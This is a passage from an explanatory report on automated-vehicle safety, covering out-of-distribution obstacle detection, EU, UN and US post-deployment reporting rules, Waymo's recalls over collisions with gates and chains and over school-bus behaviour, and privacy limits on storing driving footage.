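The paper is a proposal and does not measure whether any of the three uses makes driving safer. It came out of the SALIENCE4CAV project, which used mainly theoretical methods, with simulations in some cases, according to the project page of its funder, Vinnova (*SALIENCE4CAV*).

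The release criterion can mislead for road obstacles because a low rate of unfamiliar scenes can mean either that the network's training covers its surroundings or that the detector misses what is new. Ilyas and colleagues tested an object detector trained only on known classes and counted an obstacle as found if the detector placed a box of any class on it. The detector found 142 of the 557 obstacles on one benchmark. Training with inserted objects raised this to 474. A release test should therefore include obstacles that the testers know are there.

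Waiting for a series of unfamiliar images also delays the car's response. If the car needs five in a row at ten frames per second, it travels another 14 m at 100 km/h before it responds. That delay is acceptable when the car drives into fog but may be too long when there is a ladder on the road.

Henriksson's thesis goes further in turning a detector's output into a testable requirement. The software rejects every pixel whose OoD score exceeds a threshold $\epsilon$. If $P_\epsilon$ and $L_\epsilon$ are the predicted and true areas of a class among the remaining pixels, then

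$$\text{risk}(\epsilon) = 1 - \frac{|P_\epsilon \cap L_\epsilon|}{|P_\epsilon \cup L_\epsilon|}, \qquad \text{coverage}(\epsilon) = \frac{\text{accepted pixels}}{\text{all pixels}}$$

A stricter threshold usually lowers the risk but leaves more of the image without a usable label. For one network on Cityscapes, limiting the risk to 0.05 reduced coverage to 62%. No threshold could bring the risk down to 0.02. If the safety requirement were 0.02, engineers would have to train the network further, change the requirement or restrict where the car drives.

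The example uses training images, so results on new roads would probably be worse. A coverage of 62% is also hard to interpret without knowing which pixels the software rejected, because losing the other 38% would be only a nuisance if it were mostly sky and foliage but disabling if it were the lane ahead. Henriksson presents the requirements as research examples and recommends testing such measures on a large fleet.

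### Monitoring and reporting duties in late 2026

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) has set the European Union's rules for approving fully automated vehicles since 2022. The rules, which the European Commission (2026) amended in March, include reporting by the manufacturer once vehicles are in service. UNECE's *UN Regulation No 157* (2021), in force since January 2021, covers the narrower function of automated lane keeping. It requires manufacturers to monitor safety-relevant incidents that the system causes and report critical ones to the approval authority.

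A broader UN regulation for automated driving systems is close to taking effect. UN News (2026) reported in June that the regulation requires manufacturers to run an audited safety management system throughout the driving system's life and to monitor and report the driving system's performance on the road. *UN automated driving regulation a step change for global AV use*, a summary by the law firm Shoosmiths, adds that manufacturers must report safety-related incidents and system failures, and that vehicles must store safety-relevant data.

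The regulation is not yet in force. On 30 July, the United Nations (2026) sent the text, provisionally numbered 185, to the countries in its 1958 vehicle agreement. It counts as adopted unless more than a fifth of them object within six months, so the earliest it could enter into force is the end of January 2027.

Work on a second phase has begun. The regulation-tracking site GlobalAutoRegs lists an emergency recovery plan for fleet-wide failures among the changes proposed in October 2026.

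The United States does not belong to the 1958 agreement but takes part in a separate one, under which the UN prepared a parallel Global Technical Regulation. That text also provides for monitoring and reporting after deployment, according to *ADS* (2026) on GlobalAutoRegs. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US regulator, asked for public comments on the draft in its *Notice and Request for Comment* to help form the government's position. Such a regulation binds American manufacturers only if the government writes it into domestic rules.

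Existing American reporting duties mainly cover crashes and defects. In 2021, NHTSA ordered companies to report certain crashes that involve automated driving systems. A manufacturer that finds a safety defect must also file a recall report, even if it fixes the defect with a remote software update. The crash order does not cover near misses, so those normally stay in the company's own records.

In practice, these rules create a need for companies to search their archives by text or image, though none of them requires it, because a regulator that learns of one collision will ask about others like it. Public authorities also have few systems of their own for monitoring cars in use. Connected Automated Driving's *After-deployment continuous assessment of Automated Driving Systems*, which presents an EU project to build such a system, describes safety assessment of vehicles in use as "conceptual,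 not yet operational".

### Waymo's recall after collisions with gates and chains

Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025) documents one field issue from the first collisions to the recall. Cars using the company's fifth-generation driving software had hit chains, gates and similar barriers, but nobody was injured.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| December 2022 to April 2024 | Seven collisions with chains or gates, which NHTSA later cites |
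| 13 May 2024 | NHTSA opens a preliminary evaluation |
| 28 February to 11 December 2024 | Nine more collisions, about which Waymo informs NHTSA |
| 7 November 2024 | Waymo releases software that makes such collisions much less likely |
| 26 December 2024 | The whole fleet has the new software |
| 1 May 2025 | Waymo's Safety Board decides on a recall |
| 12 May 2025 | Waymo files the recall report |

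The recall covered 1,212 vehicles, all of which received the update more than four months before the filing. That number includes every vehicle capable of driverless operation that had used the older software, so it does not measure how often a car encountered a chain. The filing also omits mileage, which is needed to calculate a collision rate.

Waymo attributed the collisions to how the system detected the object or responded to the detection. The form's cause field contains only the code for "not reported". The case therefore doesn't show that chains and gates were unknown to Waymo's software. Neither is among the 19 Cityscapes classes, but Waymo may well have trained its own models on both.

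According to Waymo, it had already identified these barriers as an area for improvement through its internal safety processes and was working on updates when NHTSA began its evaluation. Nothing in the filing indicates that the company searched recorded images to find the additional collisions or to develop the update.

The dates show why a first list of events is rarely enough. At least one of the nine additional collisions, on 28 February 2024, happened during the same period as the seven that NHTSA had cited. Another happened on 11 December, after the new software was released but possibly before it had reached every car. Whether that car had the update matters a great deal for judging the remedy, but the filing does not include this information.

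A chain would also be hard to retrieve, because thin objects are difficult to detect and fill little of their image crops. Engineers might more easily find recordings of human drivers who stop in front of an apparently open driveway and turn around, and could then check those places for chains. A search for "gate" would not distinguish open gates from closed ones, which call for opposite decisions.

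### Learning before a collision

A drawback of retrieval after an incident is that somebody may already have been hurt. In the gate and chain case, two years passed between the first cited collision and the completed update, and it was partly luck that the obstacles were not people.

Engineers may be able to identify a dangerous kind of obstacle before the first collision by searching recordings for near misses. If a car hits a given kind of obstacle in one of 20 encounters, the chance that the first ten encounters pass without a collision is 60% ($0.95^{10}$). Engineers who search regularly for hard braking, late swerves and obstacles first detected at short range could notice the pattern in those ten. If the car hits the obstacle in half of its encounters, the chance of ten encounters without a collision falls to 0.1%.

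Another Waymo recall shows that a company can act on warnings before a collision occurs. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) concerns cars that behaved wrongly around stopped school buses. Waymo knew of 12 traffic citations, the first from 25 September 2025, and of no collisions. It began rolling out a tested correction on 5 November, about six weeks after the first citation, and finished on 17 November. These warnings came from the authorities rather than from a search of Waymo's data, and a school bus is a familiar object. The authorities would not issue a citation for a near miss with a ladder, so the company would have to find it in its own data.

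Developers can also search for obstacles before any driverless car is on the road, using recordings of human driving in the area where they plan to operate. Each kind of obstacle they find can become a test for the first release.

Searching recorded driving data for near misses shortens the delay before engineers learn of a weakness, but it does not protect a car during its first encounter with an unknown obstacle. Some objects will be new to every archive, and for those the car depends on its detector and on driving slowly enough to stop. Searches can also miss relevant events. If a car passes close to an undetected board without braking or swerving, the recording contains little that would help a search find the event.

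### Privacy and the length of storage

Regular searches for near misses require companies to keep footage of uneventful drives. The footage shows pedestrians, number plates and the places where people live and work, and these people did not agree to be filmed. In the EU, the General Data Protection Regulation applies if the images can identify someone. A company needs a legal basis and a specific purpose for keeping them, must limit the data to what that purpose requires, and must not store it in identifiable form for longer than necessary. Possible future usefulness is a weak purpose, but finding unforeseen hazards depends on data whose use nobody could specify in advance.

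Storing only crops of detected obstacles reduces the conflict with privacy, since a picture of a ladder rarely identifies anyone. Some risk remains because a detector can flag a person in an unusual costume or posture, and the time and place of a recording can reveal whose drive it was. Blurring faces and number plates leaves most obstacles intact, but it may hide where a pedestrian was looking, which matters when engineers investigate a collision with a person.

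The recordings required by vehicle rules will probably be too short to help investigators find earlier encounters with an obstacle. A May 2026 proposal for the Global Technical Regulation, also on GlobalAutoRegs, would set the recording interval for camera images at seven seconds before and after an event. At 50 km/h, seven seconds cover the last 97 m of the approach, which is enough to study most collisions with an obstacle. But to find earlier encounters, investigators also need recordings of drives on which nothing triggered the recorder.

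Deleting full recordings early protects the privacy of the people in them but prevents a later search of them with a better detector. A reasonable compromise would be to keep short clips of confirmed obstacles for as long as the safety case relies on them, and to delete most other footage after a fixed period. A small random sample of that other footage could be kept longer, with faces and plates blurred and access limited to a few people, so that auditors can check what the search missed.
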